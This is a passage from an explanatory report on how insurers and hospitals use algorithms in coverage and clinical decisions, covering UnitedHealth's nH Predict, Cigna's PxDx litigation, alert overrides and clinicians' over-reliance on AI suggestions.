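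UnitedHealthcare has used software to speed up individual reviews. In April 2021, a company committee approved a tool called Machine Assisted Prior Authorization, according to records that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained. The company committee heard that a doctor or nurse still had to verify that "the primary evidence is acceptable", which suggests the tool picks out evidence for the reviewer to check. In tests, the tool had shortened the average review by six to ten minutes.

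This design is more promising than PxDx because the reviewer has clinical evidence to examine. The time saved is longer than Cigna's entire handle time for a prior authorization, so UnitedHealthcare's reviews must have been considerably longer to begin with.

Whether the tool makes reviews worse depends on how reviewers used to spend the minutes it saves. Suppose a reviewer used to spend 15 minutes on a case, nine searching through faxed records and six weighing the evidence, and the tool cuts the total to seven. If the reviewer now spends one minute finding the evidence and six weighing it, the tool has removed only tedious work. But the reviewer might instead spend five minutes confirming that the passages the tool selected are accurate and two deciding what they mean. That would produce the same average saving of eight minutes but leave less time to weigh the evidence.

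To distinguish these possibilities, UnitedHealthcare could record which pages reviewers open and how long they spend on each. It could also randomly assign similar requests to review with or without the tool, then have specialists judge the complete files without knowing whether the first reviewer had used it. The most informative files would be those where the decisive fact lies outside the passages the tool selected. If reviewers found that fact as often with the tool as without it, the tool probably saved only time they would have spent searching. If they missed it more often with the tool, the tool had also reduced the thought they gave to the case.

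Even if the tool saves only search time, reviewers may miss information they might have found while searching. A nurse looking for a scan report may come across a record of a recent fall that the doctor's letter didn't mention.

The specialists would need to check approvals as well as denials. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after hospital stays rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company introduced several kinds of automation. The timing doesn't show that this tool contributed. If it did, reviewers could have been either finding more evidence against requests or examining them less closely.

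### The Labor Department's case against UMR

In July 2023, the Labor Department sued UMR, a claims administrator owned by UnitedHealth that runs health plans for large employers, over bulk denials. UMR later settled. It had allegedly compared the diagnosis code on each emergency room claim with two lists, "True ER" and "Sudden and Severe", and denied the claim without further review if the code was on neither (BenefitsPRO, 2023).

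Federal law instead requires a "prudent layperson" standard, under which the test is, broadly, whether a sensible person without medical training would have thought the patient's symptoms were an emergency. For example, a man who goes to the hospital with chest pain may learn that he only has heartburn. He was right to go, but heartburn would not be on a list of serious diagnoses. As with van Terheyden's blood test, the symptoms justified the care, and a diagnosis code may not record them.

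For urine drug tests, the complaint alleged that UMR "applied no standard and simply denied all the claims" from 2015 to 2018, as quoted in the Star Tribune's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*. Healthcare Dive reported that UMR allegedly changed the policy only after it determined that 98% of the denials from emergency rooms had been overturned on appeal.

In February 2025, UMR agreed to pay at least $20.25 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Settles With Labor Department for $20 Million* (2025). Patients with covered drug tests were to receive $68.85 per claim, and up to $103.27 more if they could document their costs. UMR also had to reprocess the emergency claims and pay a penalty equal to 10% of the total payments. The denials had affected at least 2,136 employer plans, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M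 to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*. UMR agreed to the court order but did not accept everything the Labor Department said in support of it.

### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Cigna, by contrast, had doctors sign the PxDx denials, and a class action filed in California in July 2023 tests whether that was enough. A former executive who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that his team thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

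Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that PxDx merely checks whether a patient's plan covers a treatment, and that its medical directors make the decisions. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected the second argument. The plaintiffs said their plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Judge Dale Drozd ruled that this promise could not mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

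The judge reached a similar conclusion about a California law under which only a competent licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. This rule is older than the state's 2025 law on AI. He reasoned that doctors could not even oversee the algorithm if they spent 1.2 seconds on each request. He also held that ERISA does not expressly override the rule, because the rule regulates insurance.

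This is the clearest judicial statement so far that a signature alone may not count as review, but it is a preliminary ruling. The judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and he made no finding about how long the reviews took. He dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for benefits because none had identified plan terms that entitled them to payment for their tests and treatments. He also dismissed the other claims of three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, because Cigna's evidence indicated that PxDx had not processed their bills. The other three may still seek an order requiring Cigna to change its process.

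Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026). That leaves Samantha Dababneh, who was refused payment for a vitamin D test, and Randall Rentsch, who had spinal injections for a pinched nerve. Only Dababneh still has a claim under California law, because Rentsch sued too late.

By late August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna's witnesses are testifying once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut, which Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) tracks. Under the proposed schedule, the plaintiffs would request class status by October 29, 2026, and both sides would finish arguing the issue in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027.

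Cigna opposes class status partly by arguing that the reasons for denial differ "from claim to claim". The plaintiffs could use that argument against Cigna, because a doctor who signs hundreds of denials at once can't take such differences into account.

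## Whether the reviewer can disagree with the machine

At Cigna, Debby Day had the authority to correct nurses' mistakes, but each correction took time and lowered her score. People who review software's recommendations often have similar reasons not to override them. The rules may allow an override, but only if the reviewer writes a justification or gets a supervisor's approval. An override may also hurt the reviewer's performance rating, and the reviewer may get the blame if it turns out to be wrong.

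### How defaults settle borderline cases

Suppose 100 nursing home patients reach the day software predicted they would be ready to leave. A reviewer believes that 20 clearly need more care, 20 are clearly ready to leave, and 60 are borderline. If extending a stay takes the same effort as ending it, the reviewer might approve more time for the 20 who clearly need it and for half of the borderline patients, 50 in total.

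Now suppose coverage ends on the predicted day unless the reviewer writes a justification and accepts a mark on their record. A reviewer who does this only when sure will extend 20 stays. If coverage instead continued unless the reviewer justified ending it, the same reviewer would let 80 continue. The reviewer has the same formal power under both defaults, but the 60 borderline cases all follow the default.

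The time an override takes also matters. A reviewer who would spend an hour correcting a definite error has reason to make a six-minute override if the chance of error is above 10%. If the override takes 30 minutes, the chance has to be above 50%.

### How nH Predict works

The best-documented insurance example is nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Much of the public evidence comes from a 2023 investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT, who used internal documents and interviews with a small number of current and former employees. Their articles are collected on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

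Under traditional Medicare, a patient who has spent three days in a hospital can typically get up to 100 days in a nursing home. nH Predict estimates how many days a particular patient will stay. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnoses, age and living situation, and answers questions from menus, such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The program then searches a database of six million past patients for similar cases. Its six-page report includes the patient's likely therapy needs, an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, the program estimated 17 days.

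Even if these estimates are right on average, many patients will need longer. Past stays may also be a poor guide to medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that length of stay "is not some biological variable". Some earlier patients left because they couldn't afford to stay, and others stayed because they had no family to help at home. When STAT investigated, naviHealth had published no study of the tool's accuracy.

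### Who can extend a stay and who can end it

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing supported by executives' sworn statements, describes how the company divides the work. About 1,500 care coordinators, whom STAT calls case managers, follow patients during their stays. They may approve more days but can't refuse them. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still needs the care, one of about 122 medical directors decides.

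That is about 12 coordinators for each medical director. If every coordinator had 27 patients, as one case manager interviewed by STAT did, each director would have about 330, although only the doubtful cases would reach the director.

In principle, this arrangement favors patients, because one person can extend a stay but it takes two to end one. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is not used in denials. It says coordinators use the tool to plan safe discharges and to help choose when to check whether a patient still qualifies.

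Even this limited use could affect denials. Each review is an opportunity to end coverage, so an early prediction can lead to an early denial even if nobody looks at the prediction when deciding. UnitedHealth says coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the schedule. But STAT reported that naviHealth directed them to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm projected.

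### The 3% and 1% targets

In 2022, naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had projected. For 2023, it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. In STAT's example, if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for 10 patients, their stays could add up to no more than 101 days, compared with 103 under the 2022 target.

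Suppose nine of the ten patients leave on the predicted day, but the tenth develops pneumonia and needs another week. The total is then 107 days, and the case manager can meet the 2023 target only by cutting six days from the other stays. The 2023 total also included "short stays", in which patients chose to recover at home or soon returned to the hospital. If a patient with a ten-day prediction went back to the hospital after three days, that would free seven days for other patients, so a bad outcome could help the case manager meet the target.

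A case manager who made every decision correctly could still miss such a narrow target. With 27 patients at a time and stays of 17 days, a case manager would follow about 580 patients a year, whose predicted stays total 9,860 days. If the predictions are right on average and the time patients need varies around them with a standard deviation of eight days, the standard deviation of the total is 8 × √580, or about 193 days, while the 1% margin is 99 days. By chance alone, about 30% of case managers would exceed the 1% target in a given year, compared with about 6% for the 3% target. The eight days are an assumption, but greater variation would make both targets harder to meet.

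### What disagreement cost the staff

Several former employees told STAT they found nH Predict helpful and objected only to how managers used it. One supported the aim of getting patients home sooner, where they generally prefer to be and are less likely to catch an infection. But if staff repeatedly tried to extend care past the predicted date, managers asked whether they needed retraining. Former case managers said missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

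Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case is not clear-cut. Another case manager's list of 27 patients had grown to 40 during one recent week. Each patient required records, meetings and conversations with the family, and the case manager said doing all of this properly was impossible. With so many patients, arguing for one patient's extension leaves less time for the others.

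naviHealth also told staff how to respond when a nursing home disagreed with a discharge. If a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, a training document instructed case managers to reply, in part, that the projection rested on a comparison with similar patients. "Why would this patient be any different?" it asked. The company said the script was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. That may be so, but it left the nursing home to prove that the patient was an exception.

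UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to use it that way. It said that medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that those decisions don't depend on a tool or on "a performance goal tied to any single quality metric". A spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients, and that supervisors would look for the reasons when a case manager missed it.

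These replies don't rule out the pressure the staff described. A target for a group of patients can affect how a case manager treats each of them, and a measure can influence behavior when it is one of several. Case managers may also feel unable to prevent denials even if a doctor makes every one. The internal documents establish that the target existed, but the evidence on how strictly managers enforced it is weaker because it comes mainly from a few people, some of them anonymous.

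### When the doctor overrules the case manager

The medical directors were supposed to correct mistakes, but in some cases they seem to have overruled staff who knew the patient better. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained that doctors were ending coverage for seriously ill patients whom case managers wanted to keep in rehabilitation. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor replied that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and that some poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated cases.

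A senior manager at naviHealth told STAT that the company didn't know of these complaints and that it trains medical reviewers to read all the documents. If the supervisor was right, the case manager had the knowledge and the doctor had the authority, so neither met all of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight.

STAT also found a case in which a naviHealth medical director cited the prediction as a patient's coverage was ending. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, had an estimated stay of 16.6 days. The director mentioned this estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, two days before her insurer issued its denial. Payment stopped on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that she was owed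 thousands of dollars. This is a single case from 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and it involved a different insurer, but it shows that a medical director could use the prediction as evidence.

Patients could appeal to an outside reviewer, but they might face another denial even if they won. One former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new records immediately after a patient won, so that naviHealth could start another review. She said the next denial usually followed within days. Gary Bent, a retired physicist recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals and lost the third. He went home with a fever and was back in the hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. naviHealth said that repeated denials can have legitimate causes, such as when a family finishes installing a ramp that the patient needs at home. It said that in other cases it disagrees with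 the outside reviewer.

### The rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorization of care after hospital stays rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 10.9% in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the rate rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022. naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, so the timing looks suspicious.

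However, these figures count requests for admission, while the targets concerned patients who were already in a nursing home. nH Predict could still have influenced decisions on admission. According to a sworn statement filed with UnitedHealth Group's memorandum, from 2019 until May 2023 staff who couldn't approve an admission to a skilled nursing facility ran an nH Predict report when they sent the request to a medical director. The requests most likely to be denied therefore came with a prediction. UnitedHealth says that its medical directors never relied on these reports to refuse admission.

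In the same period, UnitedHealthcare also worked on software for automatic approval and for finding evidence in records, and naviHealth had rules that limited what its frontline staff could approve. STAT reported that staff had to send a doctor most requests for permanent nursing home residents, as well as requests for people with wounds or with dementia that affected their therapy. One current and one former employee said the doctors usually denied these requests. naviHealth disputed this but said it did not know its denial rates. It said these patients needed a doctor's expertise, and it lifted the restrictions in November 2023. Such rules could raise denials even without a prediction, because they prevent nurses from approving the requests themselves.

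The pandemic may explain part of the increase after 2020, since some insurers temporarily relaxed prior authorization, but it doesn't explain why the rate was even lower in 2019. The subcommittee found no sign that members had less need for this care, and CVS's denial rate for it stayed relatively stable. So something specific to UnitedHealthcare probably changed, but nH Predict's effect can't be isolated from these figures.

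A better test would compare denial rates for similar requests before and after naviHealth stopped running the reports in May 2023. If the reports had been causing denials, the rate should have fallen afterwards, at least until the other rules changed in November. The Senate data can't be used for this test because they end in 2022.

### The lawsuits over nH Predict

The families of two UnitedHealthcare members sued UnitedHealth Group in Minnesota in November 2023 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. Potter writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

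The lawsuit is best known for alleging that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this is the share of challenged denials that patients got reversed, and the complaint says only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate can't be applied to all denials. The 0.2% is also doubtful if it refers to patients whose coverage ended. Across Medicare Advantage, patients filed more than 227,000 fast appeals against the end of rehabilitation coverage in 2022, according to STAT. If those appeals covered 0.2% of all such decisions, plans would have made about 113 million decisions, several times their total membership.

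In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealthcare promises in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say that nH Predict made them instead.

The two sides then disagreed about which documents UnitedHealth had to hand over. UnitedHealth offered evidence that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. It argued that care coordinators' performance targets were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. That argument would have limited the case to the people with formal power to deny care.

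The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) rejected that argument in March. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017. She also ordered documents on whether the company had designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgment, but not the tool's source code or data. UnitedHealth had until April 29 to comply, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The order decides only that the records are relevant, not how the company used the tool.

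According to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), one way to measure damages is by how much members overpaid in premiums because they did not get the promised review. On that theory, a member could have a claim even if a proper review would have led to the same denial. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices a regulator has approved. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed it to add this defense on September 1 and gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts. At that point, the plaintiffs had not asked the court to certify a class.

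Humana also used naviHealth and faces a similar class action, which was still pending in late September, according to Potter. One family in that case is Susan Hagood's. Her doctors wanted to send her to a long-term acute care hospital after kidney failure and other problems, but Humana would pay only for a nursing home, and stopped paying for that after two weeks. The refusal to pay for the hospital may not have involved nH Predict, since UnitedHealth says naviHealth uses the tool only for skilled nursing facilities. Humana says that only physicians deny requests and that it uses "augmented intelligence" to speed up and approve them.

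### Overrides that need permission

Some hospitals make staff get approval before they override an alert. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Bannon, 2023) describes the case of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. A computer alert indicated that one of her patients might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe thought the alert was wrong because his leukemia could produce similar blood results, but the hospital's rules called for a blood test. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but she risked discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the blood, and the patient did not have sepsis.

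This rule is easier to defend than naviHealth's target. Sepsis can kill within hours, while a needless blood test usually does much less harm, so it makes sense for the test to go ahead when a nurse is unsure. A doctor who knows the patient can also approve an exception quickly. The threat of discipline is harder to justify. A nurse may lose her job if she dismisses a true alert but breaks no rule by following a false one, so she has a strong reason to comply even when she is probably right to doubt the alert.

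### When Arkansas removed nurses' discretion

Nurses in Arkansas's Medicaid program used to assess people with disabilities and decide how many hours of help they would get at home each week. In 2016, the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. Nurses still asked the assessment questions, but they could no longer change the number of hours a person received.

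Lecher (2018) reports in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* that an algorithm cut the care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Lawyers who challenged the system found that it had handled some conditions incorrectly, including cerebral palsy. A nurse sitting with a patient might have noticed that the result made no sense, but had no power to correct it.

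In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from applying the method to the people who had sued. A trial judge ruled against the state again in 2018. The plaintiffs won because the state had not given the public proper notice of the change, so the case doesn't establish a right to have a nurse overrule an algorithm. A state that followed the correct procedure might be able to adopt a similar system.

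### Blame without control

Even a reviewer who can't change a decision may have to answer for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

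naviHealth's case managers partly fit this description. Lynch said that some relatives screamed at her when coverage was about to end, and she told them that she was just a messenger. She faced discipline if patients stayed too long and anger if they left too soon. The medical directors are more complicated. UnitedHealth's defense depends on their having made every denial, which makes them responsible for the decisions, but the families sued the companies and not the doctors. Elish's idea fits Beebe's position better, since she would have faced the consequences personally for departing from an alert she had not designed.

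Fear of blame can also make reviewers less willing to disagree. If a case manager lets a predicted discharge date stand and the patient falls at home, people can also blame the doctor and the algorithm, but she alone is responsible for extending a stay if an auditor later finds the extension unnecessary.

### The case for limiting overrides

Arkansas had a serious argument for its algorithm. When nurses set the hours, two people with the same needs could get different amounts of help depending on who visited them. A fixed formula treats them alike, and lawyers can examine it for errors, as they did in Arkansas. Bias in hundreds of nurses' separate judgments is much harder to find.

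People's judgment may also be less accurate than the machine's. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts with statistical methods in medicine and psychology. The statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only eight studies. Reviewers who may override a good formula whenever they like can easily make its results worse.

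Insurers can add that nursing homes have a financial reason to keep patients. STAT acknowledges that some facilities used to keep patients as long as possible and bill Medicare for unneeded care. A case manager who always accepts the nursing home's opinion is no more independent than one who always accepts the algorithm's. After buying naviHealth, UnitedHealth had many new clinical employees, and it was reasonable to want them to apply the same standards.

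These arguments work best when the formula predicts what matters and someone can check whether it was right. nH Predict meets neither condition well. It estimates how long similar patients stayed, but coverage under Medicare's rules depends on whether this patient still needs skilled care every day. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a federal judge held that nursing home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy, and that the government can't let insurers' "blanket rules" replace it.

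The targets also made the tool's accuracy harder to check. If managers press staff to end stays on the predicted date, patients will leave on that date and the predictions will look accurate. Adding those stays to the database would let the targets influence future estimates.

An employer can still monitor how often its staff depart from a tool. If one case manager extends half of all stays and another extends almost none, a supervisor should find out why, perhaps by reading some of both case managers' files and judging whether the patients met Medicare's criteria. A target based only on days penalizes case managers equally for justified and careless extensions.

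## What clinicians catch when they check machine output

A reviewer who has enough time and is free to disagree must still notice when the machine is wrong. Clinicians fail at this in two opposite ways. They dismiss most warnings about drugs and sepsis, including some correct ones, yet they often accept wrong advice from diagnostic software. Both failures may occur because people who can't examine every output closely tend to do what has usually turned out right. They dismiss warnings when most are false alarms and accept suggested diagnoses when most are correct. They then make few mistakes on typical cases but miss the exceptions that review is meant to catch.

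### Drug alerts

A doctor can usually override a warning from prescribing software by choosing a reason from a list. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts from 2023 in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening.

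Many of these overrides were probably sensible. Most of the allergy alerts concerned opioids, and the most common recorded reactions were itching, rash and nausea. Itching and nausea are frequent side effects of opioids and don't necessarily mean the patient is allergic.

In Poly and colleagues' review, researchers who examined patients' charts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The range was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for warnings that two drugs interact. Experts within a study mostly agreed with one another, but each study had its own criteria, so part of this range may reflect the criteria rather than the doctors. The most common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A colleague can check the record for past tolerance, but the override doesn't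 show whether the doctor went on to monitor the patient.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 158 were inappropriate and exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. Poly and colleagues' review included five studies that tracked harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

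Doctors also sometimes override alerts for reasons other than disagreement. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was wanting to repeat the measurement first, which is good practice.

Clinicians pay more attention to alerts that are specific to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning about common painkillers that appeared only for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. Based on the published counts, they accepted 96% when the patient had no earlier prescription for such a drug and 40% when the patient had one. They were evidently using what they knew about the patient, although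 having taken a painkiller before doesn't prove that it is safe.

Alerts can do some good even if doctors dismiss most of them. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Seven studies reported better results for patients, such as fewer falls. The evidence is weaker than the total suggests, because only 13 of the studies were randomized trials. Eight of those 13 found that prescribing improved, compared with 50 of the other 56.

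### Sepsis alerts and the number of warnings

Staff have good reason to ignore alerts that are nearly always wrong. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells a widely used model that predicts sepsis. When researchers tested it in two county emergency departments, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. That is about 12 false alarms for each true one. Among patients with sepsis who triggered an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

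A nurse in those departments who dismissed every alert would have been right more than nine times in ten, but would have missed every patient an early warning could have helped. Staff elsewhere seem to have come close to dismissing every alert. At one major health system, they acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

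Many hospitals let staff mute the alerts temporarily, which can make them less reliable. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested a later version of Epic's model and simulated the effect of muting. With muting, the model's ability to distinguish patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not fell to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often set off false alarms early in their stay. If a nurse mutes the alert then, it may still be muted when sepsis develops.

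Johns Hopkins had more success with another sepsis alert system, TREWS, which it developed with continuing advice from nurses and intensive care doctors. A trial at several sites found that fewer patients died of sepsis. The two systems also differ in their data and in how well hospitals supported them, so the staff's involvement may explain only part of the difference in results.

The number of alerts seems to matter too. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per patient visit rose. It also describes an academic hospital where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, and the hospital withdrew and redesigned the system. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician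 prescribing patterns* reports that nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift said they were less vigilant, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on nurses' own accounts. The effect of alert volume is also hard to separate from the effect of alert quality, because a system that sends more alerts usually sends more pointless ones.

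### Alerts that block an order

A hospital can also make an alert harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a specialist hospital with three levels of alert. Reminders stopped 1% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and mandatory alerts stopped 97%. The levels covered different kinds of problems, so these differences don't isolate the effect of making an alert harder to dismiss. Fewer than 3% of alerts were mandatory.

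Blocking works best where a mistaken block does little harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes an earlier program that made doctors phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. Only 3% of the blocked orders led to a call. The program saved about $184,000 in two years, not counting doctors' time on the phone.

Blocking a drug order is riskier. Bell and colleagues describe a randomized trial of an alert that made it very difficult to order a certain antibiotic for patients on the blood thinner warfarin, because the combination can cause bleeding. The alert improved prescribing overall, but some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late and some doctors stopped the warfarin by mistake, so the researchers ended the trial early. Bell and colleagues do not count these consequences as actual harm to patients. Still, the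 trial shows why blocking is a weak cure for alert fatigue. Blocking makes doctors comply with wrong alerts as well as right ones, which removes part of the human check.

### Wrong advice that clinicians accept

Diagnostic software creates the opposite problem because it is usually right. Some early evidence comes from mammography, where older detection software that marked the wrong places on a scan led readers to miss cancers they had found without it, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

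*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced readers, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. The drop in accuracy from right to wrong suggestions somewhat overstates the harm done by the wrong ones, because the right ones had helped the radiologists.

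Later research also found that wrong advice from AI tends to lower clinicians' performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reported this effect in nine of the ten studies it compared. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software was right and 40% when it was wrong.

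People also defer to other people in this way. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labeled as human or AI. A medical director who relies on a nurse's mistaken summary may therefore do no better than one who relies on a language model's.

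Doctors would also make some of the same mistakes without the advice, since a case that misleads software can mislead a person too. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o generated suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only about half.

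When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis in 56% of consultations where they could see the suggestion and 39% where they could not. The 17-point gap is a better estimate of the harm than the 56%, although the experiment was too small to rule out chance. Overall, the assistant seemed to help. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. But the doctors without it had no reference tools, and the company that makes the assistant is one of the authors' listed affiliations.

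### Wrong answers with citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers catch more errors when the software shows its evidence. In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 written questions about skin disease without help. They then saw answers from CORA, a language model system that looks up passages in medical texts and cites them. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answers.

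The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But they were poor at catching CORA's errors. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In those 92, the physicians had the right answer 48 times (52%) before they saw CORA's answer and 31 times (34%) afterwards.

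The citations made a large difference in both directions. When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited passages seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians often missed this.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control how convincing the citations were. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had persuaded them. Even so, the result gives some support to Mello and colleagues' worry about insurance, that a tool gathering the evidence may also lead the reviewer to a conclusion.

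Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them images of what the AI had relied on did not solve the problem. But in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians were better at correcting a language model's errors when it explained its reasoning. Clinicians may find more to disagree with in a written argument than in a highlighted image or a relevant-looking source.

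### Drafted replies to patients

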